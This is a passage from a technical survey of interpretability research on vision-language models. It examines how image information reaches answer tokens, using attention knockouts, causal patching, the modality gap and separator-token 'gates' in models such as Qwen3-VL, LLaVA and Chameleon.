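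Because the image came first, the earlier questions could not change the image tokens. They could still help by adding useful text, or by taking up image information and passing it on to later questions. To separate these effects, Guo and colleagues stopped the earlier questions from attending to the image. The current question could still attend to the image and to the text of the earlier questions. They did this in the 14 models that support custom masks, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3.

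Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by between 0.07 and 4.05 percentage points and by 1.77 points overall. The drop was small, but the current question could still attend to the image directly, so only the contribution of the earlier questions was missing. Of the answers that the shared prompt had corrected, 24.6% were wrong again.

This is a clear case of in-set attention, here from a later question to an earlier one, carrying image information.

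Earlier questions also helped the model answer later ones about parts of the image that the earlier ones had not covered. In runs without a knockout, Guo and colleagues separated out the questions whose target region did not overlap with that of any earlier question. For these, 18.6% of the errors disappeared among the second to fifth questions in a prompt, and 22.5% among the eleventh to sixteenth. Over all positions after the first, the rate was 20.9%, compared with 15.0% when the preceding questions were arithmetic and word tasks without an image. The tokens of a question about one object thus seem to hold information that helps with another. This evidence, which comes from recent models, fits poorly with the idea that only content related to the question crosses from image to text. The tokens need not hold a description of the other object, since a rough sense of the scene may be enough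 to direct a later question's attention to the right place. Later questions did focus their attention more on their targets when they followed questions about the same image.

To find the layers responsible, Guo and colleagues blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image in one window of layers at a time, each covering about a sixth of the network. In 12 of the 14 models, blocking had the largest effect in a window centred between 30% and 64% of the way through the network, deeper than either drop in LLaVA-1.5-13b. The later question's focus on its target weakened most in a window that began 3 to 11 layers deeper, as expected if information flows from the image to the earlier question first and from there to the later one.

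Blocking the most sensitive window undid 13.8% to 33.8% of the corrected answers, but only 0% to 6.3% of the answers that were right in both settings. Guo and colleagues see this as proof that the block removes the help from earlier questions and leaves ordinary perception intact. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the model is probably less certain of the corrected answers, which it got wrong when asked each question alone, so any disturbance would overturn them more easily. But blocking the deepest layers undid at most 5% of the same corrected answers, so their fragility alone cannot explain the losses.

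## Two routes from the image to the answer

Knockouts show how well a model performs without certain attention links, but not which links it uses when all of them are open. In the car example, the plate number could reach the last token straight from the image patches (the direct pathway) or by way of the question tokens (the text-mediated pathway). Strict separation is false either way, because both pathways begin with text positions attending to the image. The difference matters to researchers who sort activations by position, as Huang and colleagues do. If a model used only the direct pathway, the plate number would need to reach only the last token's position, whereas the text-mediated pathway also puts it at the positions of the question tokens.

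There are three separate questions about a pathway: whether the model uses it, whether the model needs it, and whether it would be enough by itself. Suppose the last token reads the plate number from the patches, while the token "plate" holds a copy that has no effect on the answer. The model uses the direct pathway but may not need it, because it might be able to use the copy if that pathway were blocked. A knockout tests whether the model needs a pathway. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to leave the links open and change the information that travels along them.

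### How causal patching works

Causal patching uses two prompts with the same question but different pictures. Suppose the plate starts with K in the original photo and with 7 in the counterfactual one. Researchers first run the model on the counterfactual photo and save its hidden states. They then run it on the original photo, but at a chosen layer they replace the hidden states of one group of tokens, such as the question tokens, with the saved ones and let the run continue. If the model now answers "7", the question tokens at that layer held information about the plate that later layers use.

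Salazar, Frank and colleagues, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score. It tracks the probability of the answer that is correct for the counterfactual photo. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be that probability in the run on the original photo, $p_{\text{cf}}$ in the run on the counterfactual photo and $p_{\text{patch}}$ in the patched run. Then

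$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{cf}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.02 for the original photo, 0.92 for the counterfactual photo and 0.65 after patching, the score is (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70, meaning the patch moved the probability 70% of the way from its original value to its counterfactual value. Salazar and colleagues use only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, and they limit the score to between 0 and 1.

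Patching one layer at a time can distinguish the two pathways. If the last token reads the plate number directly from the image tokens in layer 25, patching the image tokens changes the answer at any layer before that, and patching the question tokens never does. If the question tokens instead pick up the plate number in layer 12 and the last token reads it from them in layer 25, patching the image tokens changes the answer only up to layer 12, and patching the question tokens changes it from there to layer 25.

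After a patch at a single layer, the question tokens can attend to the original photo again in the next layer and take up the original plate number. Salazar and colleagues therefore also patched the text tokens at every layer. The question tokens then carry information from the counterfactual photo throughout, while the image tokens carry information from the original. The last token can attend to both, and the answer it produces shows which of the two determines the output.

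### Which route Qwen3-VL uses

Salazar and colleagues ran these tests mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B, with three tasks: questions about what an object is (recognition), where it is relative to another object (spatial relations), and where it is in the picture (localisation). Each task had 400 synthetic images of coloured shapes on a white background, and photographs from existing benchmarks.

The two images in each synthetic pair differed in a shape or its position. Photograph pairs consisted of an image and its mirror image, which swapped left and right, or, for recognition, two photos of different objects that suited the same question, usually "What is the person holding?". The model answered all the synthetic questions correctly when given the picture but only about a quarter when given a black image, so it needed to see the picture.

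The table shows how often the answer followed the text tokens when the image tokens came from a different picture. In the remaining cases, the answer followed the image tokens.

| Task | Images | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | natural | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial relations | synthetic | 98.0% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
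| Spatial relations | natural | 91.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Localisation | synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Localisation | natural | 89.9% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

For recognition, the model took its answer from the image tokens almost every time (the 3.3% is two of 61 pairs). Patching single layers gave consistent results. Patching the image tokens continued to change the answer deep into the network, and patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer.

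For questions about spatial relations, by contrast, the image tokens determined the answer in the early layers, the text tokens in the middle layers and the last token in the final layers. Once the relation had reached the text tokens, patching the image tokens no longer changed the answer. Text-to-text attention therefore carries the decisive visual information for these questions, and treating everything at the text positions as textual would misdescribe the mechanism.

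Localisation used the direct pathway for synthetic images and the text-mediated one for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model first has to find the object named in the question, which would involve that object's word, while a lone shape on a white background needs no search. Mirroring a photo also changes the position of everything in it, whereas the synthetic pairs moved a single shape. It would help to repeat the synthetic test with a few distracting shapes added.

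The wording of the prompt matters when it changes what the text tokens have to do. The main experiments' prompt asked for a single word, but when it listed the possible answers instead ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), patching the text tokens in the middle layers began to change recognition answers. A likely reason is that the model can compare each listed shape with the picture at that shape's own position, which would fit Testa and colleagues' finding that visual information entered mainly at the answer options. Rephrasing the question without listing options, such as "Identify the shape of the object in the image", left the preferred pathway unchanged in every task.

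InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL, but its text tokens had somewhat weaker effects. Unlike those two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated pathway for localisation in synthetic images too.

### Whether the text tokens would be enough

For recognition, the question tokens had no influence when they conflicted with the image tokens. They may have lacked information about the picture, or the image tokens may have overridden the answer they contained. Salazar and colleagues distinguished these cases by removing the conflict. They gave the model an image of random noise and patched in text states, at all layers, from a run with the real picture, so any information about the picture had to come from the text tokens.

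Of the questions it had originally answered correctly, the model still got 100% right in all three synthetic tasks. For photographs, the figures were 81.9% in recognition, 94.9% in spatial relations and 95.8% in localisation. Using a black or white blank image raised recognition to 91.7% but made little difference to the other two. So by the time the model answers, the tokens of the question "What is the person holding?" contain the object's identity, even though the model normally takes it from the image tokens.

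This result counts against the separation assumption, because recognition was the task where the assumption was most likely to hold for the question tokens, and those tokens carry the answer there too. Patching with two real pictures would not have revealed this.

Salazar and colleagues got the 100% for synthetic localisation by counting an answer as correct if the right word scored highest among "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". Without that restriction, the patched model's most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the restoration score was only 0.08. The text tokens held enough information for the model to rank the four positions correctly, but not enough for it to give the right answer when any word was allowed. Even with the real image, its most likely word was "center" for 184 of the 400 pictures, so part of the problem is the model's tendency to answer "center".

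### What the model can do without

Salazar and colleagues blocked attention in every layer to find out which links the model needs. The last three columns show how many percentage points Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy changed.

| Task | Images | Accuracy | Without image | Last token cannot attend to image | Text cannot attend to image | Last token cannot attend to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 100.0% | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
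| Recognition | natural | 97.9% | 9.6% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | synthetic | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | natural | 85.1% | 26.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | synthetic | 100.0% | 24.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | natural | 55.7% | 22.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Preventing the last token from attending to the image barely reduced average accuracy, even in recognition, where the patching tests had shown that the direct pathway dominates. The one exception was on Controlled CLEVR, a set of simple two-object scenes, where accuracy on spatial relations fell by 9.6 points.

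Preventing the text from attending to the image lowered accuracy much more in the tasks that rely on the text-mediated pathway. On natural spatial relations, accuracy fell to about 50%, nearly twice what the model achieved without an image. On the synthetic version, it fell only to 89.5%, although the answer had followed the text tokens in 98% of the pairs. The model therefore uses the text-mediated pathway for these questions but can answer most of the easy ones without it.

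The last two columns seem inconsistent with each other. On the text-mediated pathway, image information must pass into the question tokens and then from them to the last token, so blocking either step should break the pathway. Yet on natural spatial relations, keeping image information out of the text lowered the score by 34.9 points, while keeping the last token from attending to the text lowered it by only 1.5.

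The special tokens, such as the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's, probably explain this. Salazar and colleagues left them out of both token sets and never blocked them. When the last token couldn't attend to the question in any layer, the model still got about 84% of the natural relation questions right, so the names of the two objects must have reached the last token through other tokens. If the image comes first, the causal mask prevents the image tokens from attending to the question, so only the special tokens after the question could have carried the names. Image information held at the question tokens could reach the last token the same way.

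Salazar and colleagues mention that the model may instead have switched to the direct pathway. But that pathway was just as open when the text could not attend to the image, and the loss was still large. Damage to the question's hidden states may have caused part of that loss, as it may have in the early knockouts in LLaVA.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the last token from attending to the text reduced accuracy far more. Accuracy on Controlled CLEVR fell by 38.2 points, nearly as much as the 42.4 points lost when the text could not attend to the image. The indirect route through special tokens seems to work much less well in that model.

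These experiments also blocked only one link at a time. None blocked the links from the image to the last token and to the question tokens at the same time, so it remains unknown how much image information the special tokens could pass on by attending to the image themselves. The knockouts show that the last token doesn't need to attend to the image, but not that the question tokens supplied the image information instead.

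The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B make it hard to infer which pathway a model needs from which one it uses. In synthetic recognition, patching indicated that the model used the direct pathway. But when the text could not attend to the image, accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. The knockout may have damaged the question's hidden states, or the question tokens may need general information from the image, such as the fact that it shows a single shape. Patching could not detect this need, because the two images in a pair differ only in which shape they show, and replacing a hidden state from one with that from the other preserves the information they share. A low restoration score for the text tokens therefore means that they do not determine which of the two answers the model gives, though the model may still need them to give either answer.

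### Backup or redundancy

Text-only models can also keep working after researchers disable a component that normally matters. A well-studied task asks GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses this example, reports that the model is about 80% accurate. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified "name mover" heads, attention heads that help the model produce the correct answer, "Mary". When they disabled the three main ones, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in scores, fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, compensated for most of the loss.

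McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar for whole layers. When they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

Salazar and colleagues see their results as a stronger form of the same behaviour, in which the model reroutes visual information through the text tokens and loses almost no accuracy. But accuracy alone can't show that the model rerouted anything, because both pathways could be active all the time, with one contributing more than the other.

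As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has to choose between circle, square, triangle and star. The direct pathway adds 8 points to the score of the shape it conveys, and the text-mediated pathway adds 3. The softmax then turns the total scores into probabilities.

- If the image tokens convey "circle" and the patched text tokens convey "square", "circle" gets a probability of 99.3% and "square" 0.7%. The text tokens appear to have no influence.
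- If the image is noise and the text tokens convey "circle", that shape gets $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 87%.
- If the last token cannot attend to the image, the result is again 87%, and the answer is still right.
- If the text tokens cannot attend to the image, "circle" gets more than 99%.

These outcomes match the pattern for recognition, although neither pathway changes its contribution. If the text-mediated pathway had the larger weight, the same arithmetic would describe spatial relations. The patching, noise and knockout results can therefore all hold without the model detecting a blockage and responding to it. The calculation also shows that a restoration score can be near zero even if the text tokens make a steady contribution, as long as that contribution is too small to outweigh the direct pathway's when the two conflict. Such a score therefore doesn't support Salazar and colleagues' conclusion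 that recognition relies entirely on the direct pathway.

The evidence for compensation was better in GPT-2 small, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured the other heads before and after the knockout and saw their effects change. A comparable test in a vision-language model would measure how much the text tokens contribute to the answer's score with the direct pathway open and with it closed. The knockout shifts the last token's attention onto the text, so some increase in the text tokens' contribution would occur automatically, and only a larger increase would indicate a backup mechanism.

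### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before these experiments, researchers had reached apparently conflicting conclusions about how image information reaches the last token. Zhang and colleagues found that it travels mainly through the question tokens, and Kaduri and colleagues found a rough description of the picture in the prompt tokens. But Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the last token takes object information directly from the image tokens.

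Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", started its reply with "It is a" and checked the next word. When they stopped the last token from attending to the object's patches and their immediate neighbours, the model kept 82% of its original performance if the block covered the middle to late layers, and 67% if it covered all layers. These were open questions about what an object is, and Salazar and colleagues also found the direct pathway for questions of this type. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions concerned relations or offered a choice of answers ("wood or metal?"), and in Salazar and colleagues' results both features favour the route through the text tokens. This difference in questions explains much of the disagreement, but not all, because some of Zhang and colleagues' questions had neither feature.

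Neo and colleagues' own figures suggest that the direct pathway was not the only one at work. In another experiment on the same kind of question, they replaced the object's image tokens and their neighbours with an average vector before the language model received them. The model then got 87% of its previously correct answers wrong. Blocking the last token's attention to those tokens in every layer made only 33% wrong. For about half of the questions, then, information from the object's patches could still reach the answer when the last token could not attend to them. It may have travelled through the question tokens, which remained free to attend to the object, or through other image tokens. (Replacing 40 random image tokens had no effect on these questions, so the loss in the first experiment was specific to the object's region.)

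Studies of spatial questions seem to conflict as well. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. This question contains a spatial relation, but its answer is a colour, and Salazar and colleagues count it as recognition.

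Cui and colleagues patched only the last token, using a counterfactual with different colours and the opposite direction. Suppose the original answer is red, the colour of the leftmost square, and the counterfactual answer is black, the colour of the rightmost square in its own picture. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching at any layer up to 19 left the answer red. From layer 20 to 22, the answer became the colour of the rightmost square in the original picture, and from layer 23 on it became black. The last token therefore holds the position of the correct square first and its colour only later. After a patch at layer 20, it must get the colour from positions that still hold the original picture. The image tokens are the likely source, because patching them still changed the answer until about layer 24 of 28.

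Another result from the same study complicates the evidence on question-related content. Cui and colleagues swapped position information between the left and right sides of the picture while keeping the colours the same. Swapping only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping whole strips of the picture, including the empty background above and below the squares, did. The background tokens thus carry information about where nearby objects are, and the model uses it.

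This weakens one reading of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, that LLaVA's lowest layers take in general image content unrelated to the question. Blocking the patches outside the relevant objects did the most harm in those layers, but they may have supplied the objects' positions instead. But Cui and colleagues did not test LLaVA, and in one of their five models, Pixtral-12B, the image encoder seemed to contribute little position information.

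They also found a possible backup inside the image tokens. When they removed the position information that the image encoder supplies, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model had computed their order itself. As with the two pathways, it may always do this, but the effect may be visible only when the stronger signal is missing.

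In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked about the relation itself, with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?". They swapped hidden states between runs on a photo and its mirror image. Their measure resembles the restoration score but tracks how much probability the original answer loses. Image tokens mattered in the early layers and text tokens in the later ones, while the words for the two objects mattered only in a narrow range of middle layers. Salazar and colleagues used a very similar design and found the same sequence for spatial relations.

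The two accounts of spatial questions are compatible if position information starts in the image tokens and the type of question determines where it goes next. To name a colour, the last token can use a position to find the correct square and read its colour. Saying whether the dog is left or right of the cat requires comparing two positions, and the words "dog" and "cat" are convenient places to hold them.

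Kang and colleagues also isolated the position information in the text. They placed objects on a 4 × 4 grid in synthetic images and recorded the hidden state of each object's word for every position. Subtracting the word's average over all positions left a vector that depended on where the object was. In prompts with real photos, they then used these vectors to alter the hidden states of the objects' words so that they encoded the opposite side. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of just under 65% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The vectors were five times as long as the hidden states they altered, so this experiment shows that the models can respond to position information in those words, but the evidence that they normally use it comes from the mirrored photos.

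The same position vectors appeared when the prompt asked only whether the objects were in the image, so the words naming the objects still carried their locations. This information may be of some use, since detecting an object may involve finding its location. But the answer does not require it, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that only question-relevant content passes from image tokens to text tokens.

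## Representations that stay apart while information crosses

A text token that has taken up a dog's location from the picture need not look anything like an image token. The modality gap between image and text states can therefore remain wide even when information crosses. (*TokenSwap* (2026) uses the same term for something else, the loss of accuracy when pictures replace words in a prompt.)

### Measuring the gap

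The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors usually have a similarity close to 0.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, sampled 200 examples from each dataset and took one image token and one text token from each example. They compared the tokens' vectors at the embedding layer, before the language model had processed them. The average similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between tokens of different modalities, so the vectors for an image token and a text token are typically close to perpendicular at this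 stage.

Hua and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and compares it with a threshold. The probe distinguished image tokens from text tokens without error on held-out examples, for every model and dataset they tested. However, a probe needs only one direction in which the two sets differ, so they may still share all the others. A measurement at the embedding layer also cannot show whether information crosses between the sets, because no attention step has happened yet.

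A third method uses nearest neighbours. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* computes the cosine similarity between an image token and every entry in the model's input vocabulary, then lists the highest-scoring words. Only the ranking matters, so a patch showing a dog could have "dog" as its closest word even if the similarity were very low.

### A gap in two dimensions

An invented example shows why a gap doesn't stop information from crossing. Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 4 for every image token and −4 for every text token. The second is 1 if the token encodes a dog, −1 if it encodes a cat and 0 if it encodes neither. A patch showing a dog is then (4, 1), and the word "animal" in the question starts at (−4, 0).

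Suppose "animal" splits its attention equally between the dog patch and itself, in a head whose value matrix keeps only the second coordinate. The attention step adds (0, 0.5), moving the word to (−4, 0.5). If the picture had shown a cat, the word would have moved to (−4, −0.5), so its second coordinate now encodes which animal is in the picture.

The gap has hardly changed. The two sets are still 8 units apart on the first coordinate, a linear probe still separates them perfectly, and the cosine similarity between the word and the dog patch has only moved from −0.97 to −0.93. To detect the transfer, a researcher would have to look at the second coordinate, or change the picture and see how the word's representation changes.

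Some evidence suggests that real models have shared coordinates of this kind. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) examined LLaVA-1.5 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, pictures of the class and text about it shared some of their most active features. The paper describes this result as preliminary and qualitative.

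In one respect the example is too tidy, because its first coordinate does nothing except label the modality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested whether this is true of Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text with one vocabulary of discrete tokens. They took the direction from the mean image embedding to the mean text embedding, normalised it to a unit vector $v$, and removed it from the hidden states:

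$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The prompts contained no images. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about following directions described in words, but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect in a related test on the model's early layers. In the larger Chameleon-30B, this way of computing the direction did not work, so it had to be derived from full sequences instead.

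The direction that separates the modalities can therefore also carry content that the model uses. Subtracting the difference between the means to remove a modality gap is risky because it may also remove some of the information that a researcher wants to compare.

### One token as a gate

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest example of information crossing a wide gap between image and text representations. It compares two kinds of model. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on images and text and can produce both. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U started from an existing language model, though the last two can also generate images.

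Across 10,000 captioned pictures, the median similarity between image and text states stayed below 0.10 at every layer of Chameleon. In Emu3 it began at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers, while in LLaVA it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When the states were clustered without modality labels, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained states from only one modality, at every depth. In the late layers of the other four models, some clusters contained both.

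Chameleon and Emu3 can describe pictures, so the wide gap between their image and text representations does not keep image information out of the text. Much of the information needed for these descriptions passes through the end-of-image token, a separator placed directly after the image.

Serra and colleagues tested which token positions hold an image's meaning. Using pictures of 100 kinds of animal, they measured what share of the 30 nearest neighbours of a token's state came from pictures of the same kind of animal. Chance would give about 1%. For the end-of-image token, the share exceeded 40% in Chameleon-7B and 25% in Emu3. The ordinary image tokens held this information in early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10.

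That loss fits poorly with the hypothesis that most content stays in its own token set. Attention copies information without erasing the source, so the transfer to the separator cannot have removed it from the image tokens. These models also learn to predict image tokens, and a more likely explanation is that their later layers may convert the states at image positions into whatever that task requires.

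High attention was again a poor indicator of a token's content. In Chameleon-7B's middle and final layers, the last image token received between 66% and 86% of the attention from text to the image, but its neighbours gave almost no information about the animal.

Serra and colleagues then blocked the text from attending to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens before it. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 (questions about photographs), a caption-quality score on COCO, and how well the model's output states group pictures of the same animal together. Higher is better in each column.

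| Model | Text cannot attend to | VQAv2 | COCO captions | Animal grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (no block) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | (no block) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | (no block) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
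| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pixtral-12B | (no block) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | image tokens | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

In Chameleon, blocking one token did far more damage than blocking all the others. In LLaVA and Pixtral the reverse was true, and Janus and VILA-U behaved in the same way. (Hua and colleagues list LLaVA-OneVision among the models without image markers, so the token blocked there may not be a true separator, but the other three models support the same conclusion.)

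Calling the separator a "gate" overstates some of these results. Chameleon's caption score fell by about 44% when the text could attend only to the separator, so captions also draw on the image tokens directly. On VQAv2, Emu3 relied more on the image tokens than on the separator. In Chameleon, only the animal's identity seems to pass entirely through the separator.

LLaVA's scores of 0.00 suggest that it stopped giving usable answers, much as InternVL2 did when its query tokens could not attend to the image. A model that only lacked the picture would still guess some VQAv2 answers correctly, as Pixtral presumably did when it scored 0.37.

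The same objection applies to Chameleon, which might have failed because it needs the separator to mark where the image ends, but a patching experiment answers it. Serra and colleagues paired 20 kinds of animal. For each pair, they replaced the end-of-image state from a picture of the first animal with the state from a picture of the second, in a single layer. The prompt continued "This animal is a". In the best layers, Chameleon then preferred the second animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA. So in Chameleon and Emu3, the separator's state carries information about which animal is in the picture, as well as marking the image's end.

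In these prompts, the separator token comes before the question, so the image information it receives cannot depend on what the user asks. This matters for the hypothesis that only question-relevant content leaves the image tokens.

A model with a wide gap does not have to use such a gate. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples with the separator hidden from the text, the models' scores with that token blocked approached the normal level. Measuring the gap again after this training would be useful. If it were as wide as before, many image tokens would be passing information across it.

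### Which set a separator belongs to

The end-of-image token is hard to classify when there are only two token sets. If it counts as text, image information enters the text set at that position, and later words that attend to it are attending within their own set. If it counts as an image token, the attention from those words is cross-set. MINER puts special tokens in a third set, so information crosses twice, from image to special and from special to text. The model's computation is the same in each case, and the classification changes only which block of the attention matrix appears to carry the image information.

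The choice affects how neurons are labelled. Suppose a neuron in Chameleon is active at the separator whenever the picture shows a dog. A method like MINER would count that activation towards the neuron's importance for special tokens. Because a prompt contains so few special tokens, this one position would also strongly affect the set's average. A researcher who masked the "special-token neurons" and saw captions get worse might conclude that formatting matters a great deal, when the mask had removed information about the dog.

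Giving separators their own set is still better than grouping them with the text, because their activations would otherwise be lost among those of ordinary words. But "special" should then mean only that the activation occurred at a separator, whatever its content.

Huang and colleagues tested MINER on Qwen models, which start from a pretrained language model. The results for LLaVA and Pixtral suggest that such models don't send most image content through one separator, though their separators can carry other information. In Qwen3-VL, special tokens seemed to pass on object names when the last token could not attend to the question. Hua and colleagues found that markers also help a model distinguish image content from text content.

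In one experiment, models received a picture with a caption that described something else, along with a question about what was in either the image or the caption. The selectivity score is the share of answers taken from the requested source minus the share taken from the other, counting only answers that clearly came from one of the two. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference.

Hua and colleagues removed the markers around the image and the caption in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-14B. Selectivity fell but stayed positive, and it was also positive when they swapped the markers. The models could therefore recognise image tokens without correct markers, as expected from the modality gap. But without markers, their ability to pick out the caption dropped to around chance, probably because nothing else distinguishes a caption from the other text in the prompt.

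Hua and colleagues then removed the markers but restored the hidden states that the image and caption tokens had in a normal run. Selectivity for captions rose from near zero to about 0.6 in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3; it rose less in InternVL3. The caption tokens must have taken up information from the markers in that normal run, so even a token's modality label can come partly from a different token. One of the markers was the word "Caption", which most sorting schemes would treat as ordinary text.

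In another experiment, they trained vectors to mislead the model and added them to the markers at a chosen layer. In Qwen2.5-VL, this pushed selectivity close to −1 across a broad range of early and middle layers, so the model almost always reported the wrong source. Adding trained vectors to the image and caption tokens worked less well, and both methods lost strength in late layers. Because the vectors were trained to produce this result, the experiment shows how the markers can control the model, but the markers may have less influence in a normal run.

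### Where the gap comes from

Serra and colleagues suggest that three features of Chameleon and Emu3 together keep the modalities apart and produce the gate. The models learn to generate images as well as text, they train from scratch on both, and their image encoder captures local visual detail instead of meaning. Janus and VILA-U also generate images, yet their states mix in late layers, so image generation alone is not enough. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three features, so the comparison can't separate their effects any further.

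*Mind the Gap No More* (2026) gives a theoretical argument to the contrary. It defines the gap using the mean vectors of the two modalities and assumes that embeddings start as random draws. If a model draws its image and text embeddings from the same distribution, the two means should be nearly equal when the vocabularies are large. A model that attaches a separate image encoder starts with a gap, and the paper argues that the difference persists through the layers.

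This prediction doesn't hold in general for trained models, since Chameleon and Emu3 have the widest gaps in Serra and colleagues' comparison. This is probably because the proof starts from random embeddings, and training can still push the two sets apart later.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) look for the origin of the separation in what the tokens contain when they enter the language model. Image vectors come from an encoder that has already processed the picture, while word vectors do not yet reflect their context. In PaliGemma-3B, the nearest neighbours of a patch showing a blueberry were related patches, while the nearest neighbours of the word "car" were mostly spelling variants. They argue that early layers therefore work mainly on the text and leave the image to later layers.

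Their evidence is better for the first half of this claim than for the second. To test how much image states change across layers, they copied the states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the 18-layer model and measured the change in output probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They did the same with text states. The average divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. But copying the text states also overwrote the last token's state just before the model used it to produce the answer, while the image states were replaced when few layers remained for information to pass from image to text. A large difference between the two averages would therefore be likely even if the image states had changed a great deal.

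Shanbhag and colleagues also replaced some image vectors with the most similar vectors from the caption, and attention to those positions increased. They assume the replacement preserved the content, so they interpret the increase as the model giving more attention to tokens whose meaning is less developed. That assumption is doubtful if image and text embeddings in PaliGemma are as dissimilar as those Hua and colleagues measured in other models, because even the closest caption vector might then have little in common with the original. Inserting unrelated words as a control would show whether any text vector attracts more attention. Most tests used only 100 to 200 samples, and Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify the cause by retraining a model.

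### Convergence without crossing

In models built on a pretrained language model, image states tend to become more like text states in deeper layers. To study this, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues connected an image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it and trained only the linear projection between them (*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). The language model therefore kept exactly the features it had learned from text.

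This allowed them to use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the text-only model. If an autoencoder built for text can reconstruct an image state well, that state must be made of features the language model also uses for text. The error at layer $\ell$ is the average over the $N$ image tokens:

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert V_\ell^i - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(V_\ell^i)\rVert^2$$

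Here $V_\ell^i$ is the state of image token $i$, and $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(V_\ell^i)$ is its reconstruction. Venhoff and colleagues also counted how many features each state activated and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest features matched something in the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that layer, image states were hard to express in the text model's features.

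The image tokens' states became more like text only because they passed through layers that had been trained on text. They could not have taken in information from the words in the prompt, because they came directly after the start-of-sequence token and before all other text, so the causal mask kept them from attending to any word. The modalities can therefore converge in the vector space without any information passing from the text to the image tokens. Chameleon is the opposite case, where information can cross between the modalities without convergence.

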